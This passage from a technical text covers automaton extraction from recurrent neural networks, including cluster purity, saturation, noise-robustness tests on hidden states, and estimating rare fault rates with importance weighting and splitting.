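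For the language with the 50% success rate, the correct machine needed six states, so the attempts with k at 3, 4 or 5 could not have succeeded. With larger values of k, the results were much better and varied less.

Kolen's claim is about two nearby hidden states in the same network, with the same weights. In this experiment, each starting state had its own network, and training could adapt the weights to that state, so the experiment does not test Kolen's claim. The successful extractions are indirect evidence that these networks were not chaotic on the strings tested. A direct test would load pairs of nearby hidden states into one trained network and track how they evolve.

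Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, examined the clusters themselves. They trained 1,416 networks of four types on 59 finite-state languages and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They ran each network alongside the smallest correct machine for its language, which let them label about 10,000 hidden states per network with the machine state that each should represent. Then they checked whether various methods could sort the hidden states without putting two machine states in the same group:

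| Method | Networks sorted perfectly |
|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, using the labels | 74% |
| Logistic regression, using the labels | 91% |
| k-means, with eight clusters per machine state | 58% |
| Mean shift at its finest setting | 99% |

Linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression look for flat boundaries between labelled groups, so their results show that the hidden states usually contain the information needed to tell the groups apart. An extractor has no labels, so it must use a clustering method such as k-means. Mean shift, which groups points around peaks in their density, did best only because it hardly grouped them. At its best setting, it made up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 hidden states.

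For k-means, Muškardin and colleagues also measured how mixed the clusters were, on a scale from 0 (no mixing) to 1 (complete mixing). The average was 0.018, but the worst network scored 0.67. They conclude that clusters mostly match machine states, but that safety-critical applications should not rely on clusters alone.

The average is less reassuring for rare states, because it weights each cluster by its size. Suppose k-means puts the 12 hidden states from a rare machine state into a cluster of 500, and all the other clusters are pure. With 10,000 hidden states and a machine of twelve states, the average is about 0.002, even though no cluster represents the rare state. The number of networks sorted perfectly is a better guide here, and k-means failed to sort 42% of the networks perfectly.

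The labels also come from the correct machine rather than from the network's own behaviour. A network that is 80% accurate may have tidy functional states that differ from those the task requires, and this measure would count them as mixed. This may partly explain why mixing fell as accuracy rose during training.

Among the network types, GRUs were the easiest to sort and Elman networks with unbounded units were the hardest. Both methods that used labels succeeded perfectly on 88% of the GRUs. But Ginn and colleagues chose Elman networks because earlier work had found gated designs such as the GRU harder to extract from, so there is no settled advice on which design to prefer.

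### How training changes the picture

Training can continue to make a network's hidden states more orderly after the network has stopped making mistakes. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, trained Elman networks with 100 hidden units on the Tomita languages. Their extractor gives every string its own state, then merges two states if their hidden vectors point in almost the same direction and the network either accepts both or rejects both.

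The networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the data, but Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about twenty more. For one language, they compared the same network after two passes and after twenty. Accuracy was perfect both times, but the extractor needed far fewer strings to find the correct machine from the later version. For the first six languages, the number of states before minimisation tended to fall with further training, though it sometimes rose suddenly. For the seventh, the extractor found the correct machine in only three of five runs.

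Merrill and Tsilivis suggest that the cause is saturation. As training increases the weights, it pushes each unit's value towards −1 or 1, so the hidden states gather near the corners of a cube. Saturation would also reduce the effect of noise. Where a unit's value is 0.99, the slope of its squashing function is only 0.02, so a change of 0.01 in its total input changes its value by about 0.0002.

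They also derive how close two hidden states must be to guarantee that they belong to the same corner. With 100 units and all vectors scaled to length 1, neighbouring corners are 0.2 apart. Two vectors that pass the extractor's usual similarity threshold are at most 0.14 apart, so they must belong to the same corner if each lies within about 0.029 of its own corner. Until saturation reaches that level, the guarantee does not apply, though the extraction may still work.

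The parity study by van Rossem and Saxe explains why training should bring hidden states together at all. If two strings require the same outputs from now on and the network already handles one of them correctly, moving the other's hidden state closer is a quick way to reduce the error. In their simplified model, two such hidden states merge when

C < N × G^(n − m).

N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G is the average factor, below 1, by which the untrained network shrinks differences at each step, and C is a constant that depends on the design. If G is 0.5, each extra symbol in the shorter string doubles the right-hand side, so longer strings merge more easily.

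Merging therefore needs enough training data and small enough initial weights, and the experiments showed a sharp boundary between networks that merged their hidden states and networks that kept a separate one for every string. Both kinds learned the training strings perfectly, but on strings of 100 symbols the networks that merged were correct, while the others did no better than chance. Re-extraction from noisy copies is much more likely to work in networks that merge, and testing accuracy on strings longer than those in training is an easy way to identify them.

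Some researchers design or train networks so that nearby hidden states behave alike. Das and Mozer designed a network that treats its hidden state as one of a finite set of true states corrupted by noise, and learns to recover the true state as it trains. In 2026 Ginn and colleagues added a penalty on the spectral norm of the weights, which is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch the difference between two vectors. If the norm of the recurrent matrix is 0.5, each step at least halves the difference between two hidden states given the same input, as the halving rule does.

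That would settle the question of noise, but two strings that differ only in their first symbol would then lead to almost identical hidden states twenty symbols later, so the network could not compute parity. A network with a long memory has to shrink differences within a functional state while keeping separate states apart. Ginn and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only mildly, with a weight of 0.1. They report that it made extraction more reliable, but they published no comparison with a network trained without it.

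### Varying the size of the noise

Since neither theory nor training history settles the matter for a particular macrostate, the tester has to check. A suitable procedure is:

1. Choose several recorded members of the macrostate and draw a set of random directions for each.
2. Make copies along those directions at a series of noise sizes, each half the previous one.
3. Feed each member and its copies the same strings, and note the first symbol at which a copy's output differs from its member's.
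4. Compare the members with one another on the same strings.

The comparison should use outputs as well as macrostates. A quantizer's border can cut through a functional state, so that copies receive different macrostate labels but give the same outputs on every string tried. In that case the quantizer caused the difference in labels, and minimisation may remove it.

**The disagreement disappears.** In the one-unit memory, two quick nudges produce the hidden state 0.38, which falls back to 0.1 if blanks follow. Copies that noise carries above 0.5 rise to 0.9 instead:

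| Standard deviation of the noise | Copies that rise to 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.9% |
| 0.025 | About one in a million |

In this case, the larger noise pushed copies across a boundary, and the recorded result can be kept. The noise size at which copies begin to disagree roughly indicates the distance to the boundary and is worth storing with the entry. A transition that holds only under tiny noise may not hold the next time the network visits the same macrostate.

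**The disagreement keeps coming back.** On any one string, sufficiently small noise will normally remove the disagreement even in a chaotic network, so the tester has to try longer strings as well. With the doubling rule, a hidden state of 1/3 alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, and the output alternates between 0 and 1. If the tester places one copy on either side of 1/3, the first wrong output appears later as the copies move closer, but it always appears:

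| Distance of the copies from 1/3 | Steps until the first wrong output |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 |
| 0.0005 | 9 |
| 0.00025 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 18 |

If each halving of the noise delays disagreement by about the same number of steps, differences are growing exponentially, and splitting the macrostate will only postpone the errors. The entry should then state how many steps ahead it applies. In a robust network, there is a noise size below which no string of any length produces a disagreement. The tester can try only a finite number of strings, so differences may still grow slowly in a network that seems robust, and longer strings would reveal this.

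**The copies fall into separable groups.** The coarse quantizer described earlier put the one-unit memory's two stored values, 0.1 and 0.9, into one macrostate. With small noise and blank inputs, every copy agrees with the member it was copied from, but the members disagree with each other. If the tester pooled all the copies, about half would settle at each value however small the noise was, and the tester could mistake the result for chaos. Comparing each copy with its own member avoids this mistake. The macrostate needs a split at 0.5, just as the invented network's C needed one between its odd and even members.

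To find the boundary in a larger network, the tester can fit a classifier to the two groups. Ginn and colleagues do this when logged transitions conflict, using either logistic regression or a support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin. When there are few members, a perfect fit is not evidence of a real boundary, because a flat boundary can separate twelve vectors in almost any arrangement, however they are labeled, once the hidden state has eleven or more units. The tester should therefore fit the boundary to some of the members and check it on the others. Noisy copies of a member should go in the same set as that member, because they are nearly the same vector and would make the check too easy. If the boundary fails on the held-out members, the entry should stay unresolved until the tester has recorded more visits to the macrostate.

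## Estimating how often recovered behaviour occurs

Loading a hidden state and feeding the network a symbol shows how the network responds, but it does not show how often that situation arises in use, because the tester decides how many times to run the test. In the invented log, the network spent 12 of its 10,000 steps in C, or 0.12%. If the tester added the 600 test steps to the log, C would account for 612 of 10,600 steps, or 5.8%.

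The error would carry over to the machine. Jacobsson estimates the probability of each combination of macrostate, symbol, output and next macrostate as its share of the recorded steps. In the pooled log, 190 steps, or 1.8% of the total, would have the wrong output after c in C, although c never arrived there in ordinary use. The transition table is less affected because each entry covers only one macrostate and symbol, so extra tests of C on c do not change the entry for C on a. But if an entry leads to several macrostates, as A on b does, its proportions will depend on which starting states the tester chose.

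The rate of a behaviour in tests can be very different from its real rate. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) treat finding failures and estimating their rate as separate problems. In one experiment, controllers had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. They trained another network to predict which starting postures would lead to a fall, using data from earlier in the controllers' training, when falls were more common. Their search drew many postures at random and tried the one with the highest predicted risk. For the median controller, this search took 33 attempts to find a fall, compared with about 110,000 for random postures. The one-in-33 rate depends on how the search chose postures, so it is little help in estimating how often the controller falls.

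### Three separate rates

How often the network makes its mistake on c in C is the product of three rates:

| Rate | Meaning | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit rate | Share of steps on which the network is in C | Log | 0.12% |
| Input rate | Share of those steps on which c arrives | Log | 0 of 12, so at most 22% |
| Error rate | Share of those arrivals that give a wrong output | Re-extraction | 95% |

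The 22% is a 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/12). If the visit rate is exact, the limit for the mistake is

0.0012 × 0.22 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00025,

or 0.025% of steps. At that rate, about 2.5% of strings with 100 symbols would contain the mistake. The true rate could also be zero, if the domain never supplies c at that point.

The visit rate is imprecise because all twelve steps came from one visit. The limit calculated earlier for the combination of C and c, about 0.03% of steps, does not depend on the visit rate. It does assume that steps are independent, but this is more reasonable for the combination than for visits to C, because c took the network out of C in every test and so the combination cannot occur in long runs.

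Since the two limits nearly agree, the three rates are mainly useful for showing what to measure next. More tests of C on c could raise the error rate to at most 100%, which would barely change the result. A log ten times as long, with 120 steps in C and still no c, would lower the limit on the input rate to 2.5% and the limit on the mistake's rate to about 0.003%.

Separate rates also help when the source of inputs changes. The tester then has to measure the visit and input rates again, but can reuse the error rate if the new source brings the network to the same kinds of hidden state within C.

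### What the 95% depends on

The error rate depends partly on the tester's choices. Without the noisy copies it would have been 100%, because all twelve recorded members of C gave the wrong output. Stronger noise might have moved more copies into another region and lowered the rate in the same network.

Assuming an error rate of 100% gives the safest upper limit, 0.027% of steps. A best estimate would require hidden states sampled in proportion to how often the network visits them.

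### Importance weighting

If a tester knows those proportions, importance weighting can correct the results of tests that did not follow them. *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) explains this with a coin that lands heads once in 80 flips. A simulation can instead use a coin that lands heads once in eight flips and count each head as a tenth of a head. A thousand flips then give about 125 heads, which count as 12.5, the number expected from a thousand flips of the original coin.

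In general, let p(h) be the probability of case h in use and q(h) its probability in the tests. Let e(h) be 1 if the network makes the mistake in that case and 0 otherwise. The estimated rate from n tests is

(1/n) Σ e(hᵢ) × p(hᵢ) / q(hᵢ).

For continuous quantities, p and q are densities. The estimate is correct on average if the tests can include every case in which the mistake occurs in use.

The tests of C on b are an example, with "moves to A" in place of "makes the mistake". Half of the 200 tests started from C-odd and half from C-even, and b led to A only from C-even. Suppose that in use, the network is in C-even for nine in ten of the b's it receives in C. Each C-even test then gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the estimated share of moves to A is 100 × 1.8/200 = 90%, compared with 50% in the raw tests.

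That calculation used the figure of nine in ten, and the equivalent figure for c is missing. The tester fed the network each symbol in a third of the tests, so the weight for c is three times its input rate, and the log was not enough to determine that rate.

Noisy hidden states raise a more basic problem, because a state with continuous noise added has no chance of exactly matching a reachable one. The tests therefore include none of the cases that occur in use and, strictly speaking, the formula does not apply. The tester can fit a smooth distribution to the recorded states and use that as p, but the estimate then depends on the fit.

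Even when both distributions are smooth, the estimate can be unreliable if they barely overlap. Suppose half of the network's real visits to C fall in a region that each test has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching. A set of 200 tests will miss the region 82% of the time, and the estimate will then omit half of the real visits with nothing in the test results to reveal it. If one test does land there and shows the mistake, its weight of 500 adds 500/200 = 2.5 to a rate that cannot exceed 1.

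*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the number of tests needed is roughly exp(D). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over the cases that occur in use, where p is the probability of a case in use and q is its probability in the tests. D adds up over independent directions. If both distributions are normal with the same centre, and the tests spread twice as widely as the real states, D is 0.32 per direction. Ten directions then need roughly 25 tests, but 100 directions need tens of trillions. The paper also warns that the variance of the results is an unreliable guide to whether the sample is large enough.

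Weighting is more practical for input strings when the network predicts its own next symbol, because its predictions supply both distributions. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, used it on LSTMs trained on four kinds of sequence, including the apps people opened and the characters in Shakespeare's works. Among other things, they estimated the probability that a symbol first appears at step K. They had the LSTM generate continuations from its current hidden state, but blocked the symbol before step K and forced it at step K. The weight of each continuation is the product, over the K steps, of the total probability that the LSTM gave to the permitted symbols. For example, if K is 3 and the LSTM gave 0.99 and then 0.98 to all symbols except c, and then 0.02 to c, the weight is 0.019.

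The estimates varied less than those from ordinary sampling on all four datasets, though the advantage shrank as K grew. For a network of this type, the same method could estimate the input rate of c in C. This would be the rate the network predicts, and Boyd and colleagues did not examine how much such predictions differ from the real source.

### Importance splitting

*The Barrier Method* (2010) recommends another technique, splitting, when a distribution is accessible only through simulation, as it usually is for a tester who has a network and a source of inputs. Splitting divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common, saves the states of the runs that complete a stage, and starts many new runs from them. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) traces importance splitting to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris.

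The network that stops after 11 can illustrate this. Its fault is that it outputs 1 again if it then receives fifteen 0s in a row. Suppose the inputs are random bits, and the tester wants to know how often the fifteen symbols immediately after 11 trigger the fault. The correct answer is one in 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The tester makes five, ten and fifteen 0s the three stages and ends a run as soon as a 1 arrives:

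| Stage | Starting states | Runs | Runs that complete the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five 0s | The state after 11 | 1,000 | 34 |
| Ten 0s | The 34 saved states | 1,000 | 29 |
| Fifteen 0s and an output of 1 | The 29 saved states | 1,000 | 33 |

The estimate is the product of the three shares:

0.034 × 0.029 × 0.033 = 0.0000325,

or about one in 30,700. With 3,000 ordinary runs, the tester would have had a 91% chance of never seeing the fault.

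López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives an approximate formula for the squared relative error:

Σ (1 − pₖ) / (pₖM),

where pₖ is the chance of completing stage k and M is the number of runs per stage. Here each pₖ is 1/32 and M is 1,000, so the typical error is about 30%. Ordinary sampling would need some 350,000 runs to do as well. The formula ignores the similarity between runs restarted from the same saved state. That makes no difference in this example, where only the number of 0s matters, but in a real network a few saved states might produce most of the later successes.

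Splitting and re-extraction both load saved hidden states, but in splitting every state comes from an ordinary run, and the tester knows what share of runs reached that point. Each restart needs fresh input, because copies of a deterministic network would all do the same thing if given the same input. The fresh input must continue from the earlier input, so the tester has to save the state of the input source too. In the language made from ba, dii and guuu, for example, a source that has just produced d must continue with i after the restart. A log of past input is not enough, because it contains only one continuation of each string.

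Choosing the stages requires a measure of progress towards the event, and a poor measure would waste runs and make the estimate less precise. Choosing to count 0s was easy because the fault was already known. Budde and colleagues describe finding a good measure as notoriously difficult, and derive theirs automatically from a diagram of how component failures combine. An extracted machine could also provide a measure. Once re-extraction has found a fault, progress could be measured by the number of transitions between the current macrostate and the faulty entry.

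A limited search found no use of splitting on a recurrent network, but researchers have applied it to other kinds of network. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses it to estimate how often inputs from a chosen distribution make a network fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies it inside small transformers to estimate how often a rare token is the model's top choice, with probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion. After each stage, the method copies the surviving activations and alters them slightly, keeping them close to a distribution fitted to activations from real inputs. The estimate depends on how well that distribution matches the real one, much as the 95% for C depends on the choice of noise.

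When overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties, this method beat the strongest earlier one on one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on a two-layer model. The earlier method tended to overestimate, so it could score better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty. A tester looking for dangerous faults might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

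### Reporting fidelity on two test sets

Fidelity on ordinary inputs and fidelity on targeted tests also need separate figures. In the tests of C, the old machine predicts the next macrostate correctly for all 200 tests on a, for 100 of those on b and for none on c, or 50% overall. The repaired machine is right in 590 of the 600. On ordinary inputs the repair can affect the prediction of the next macrostate on only about 0.12% of steps, so suppose that both machines score 99% there:

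| Machine | 10,000 ordinary steps | 600 targeted tests | Both pooled | Pooled, with ten times as many targeted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 99% | 50% | 96% | 81% |
| Repaired | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The old machine's pooled score drops from 96% to 81% only because the tester ran more tests. The repaired machine's 98% is too high, since the tester used the same results to repair it. A fair score requires new starting states, preferably from visits to C that the tester did not use for the repair.

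*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares networks with simplified versions of them on balanced parentheses and computer code. The simplified versions behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of data but were less faithful on unfamiliar ones, where they often made the originals seem worse at generalising than they were. A fault seen only in an extracted machine may likewise be absent from the network, so the tester should run the network on the same input before reporting it.

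Targeted results are most informative when reported separately for each entry, because an average over entries again depends on how many tests each one received. The record for C on c could state that the output was wrong from all 12 recorded members, which came from a single visit, and from 178 of 188 noisy copies. It could also give the strength of the noise and the evidence from ordinary use, where the behaviour did not occur in 10,000 steps, giving an upper limit of about 0.03% on its frequency.
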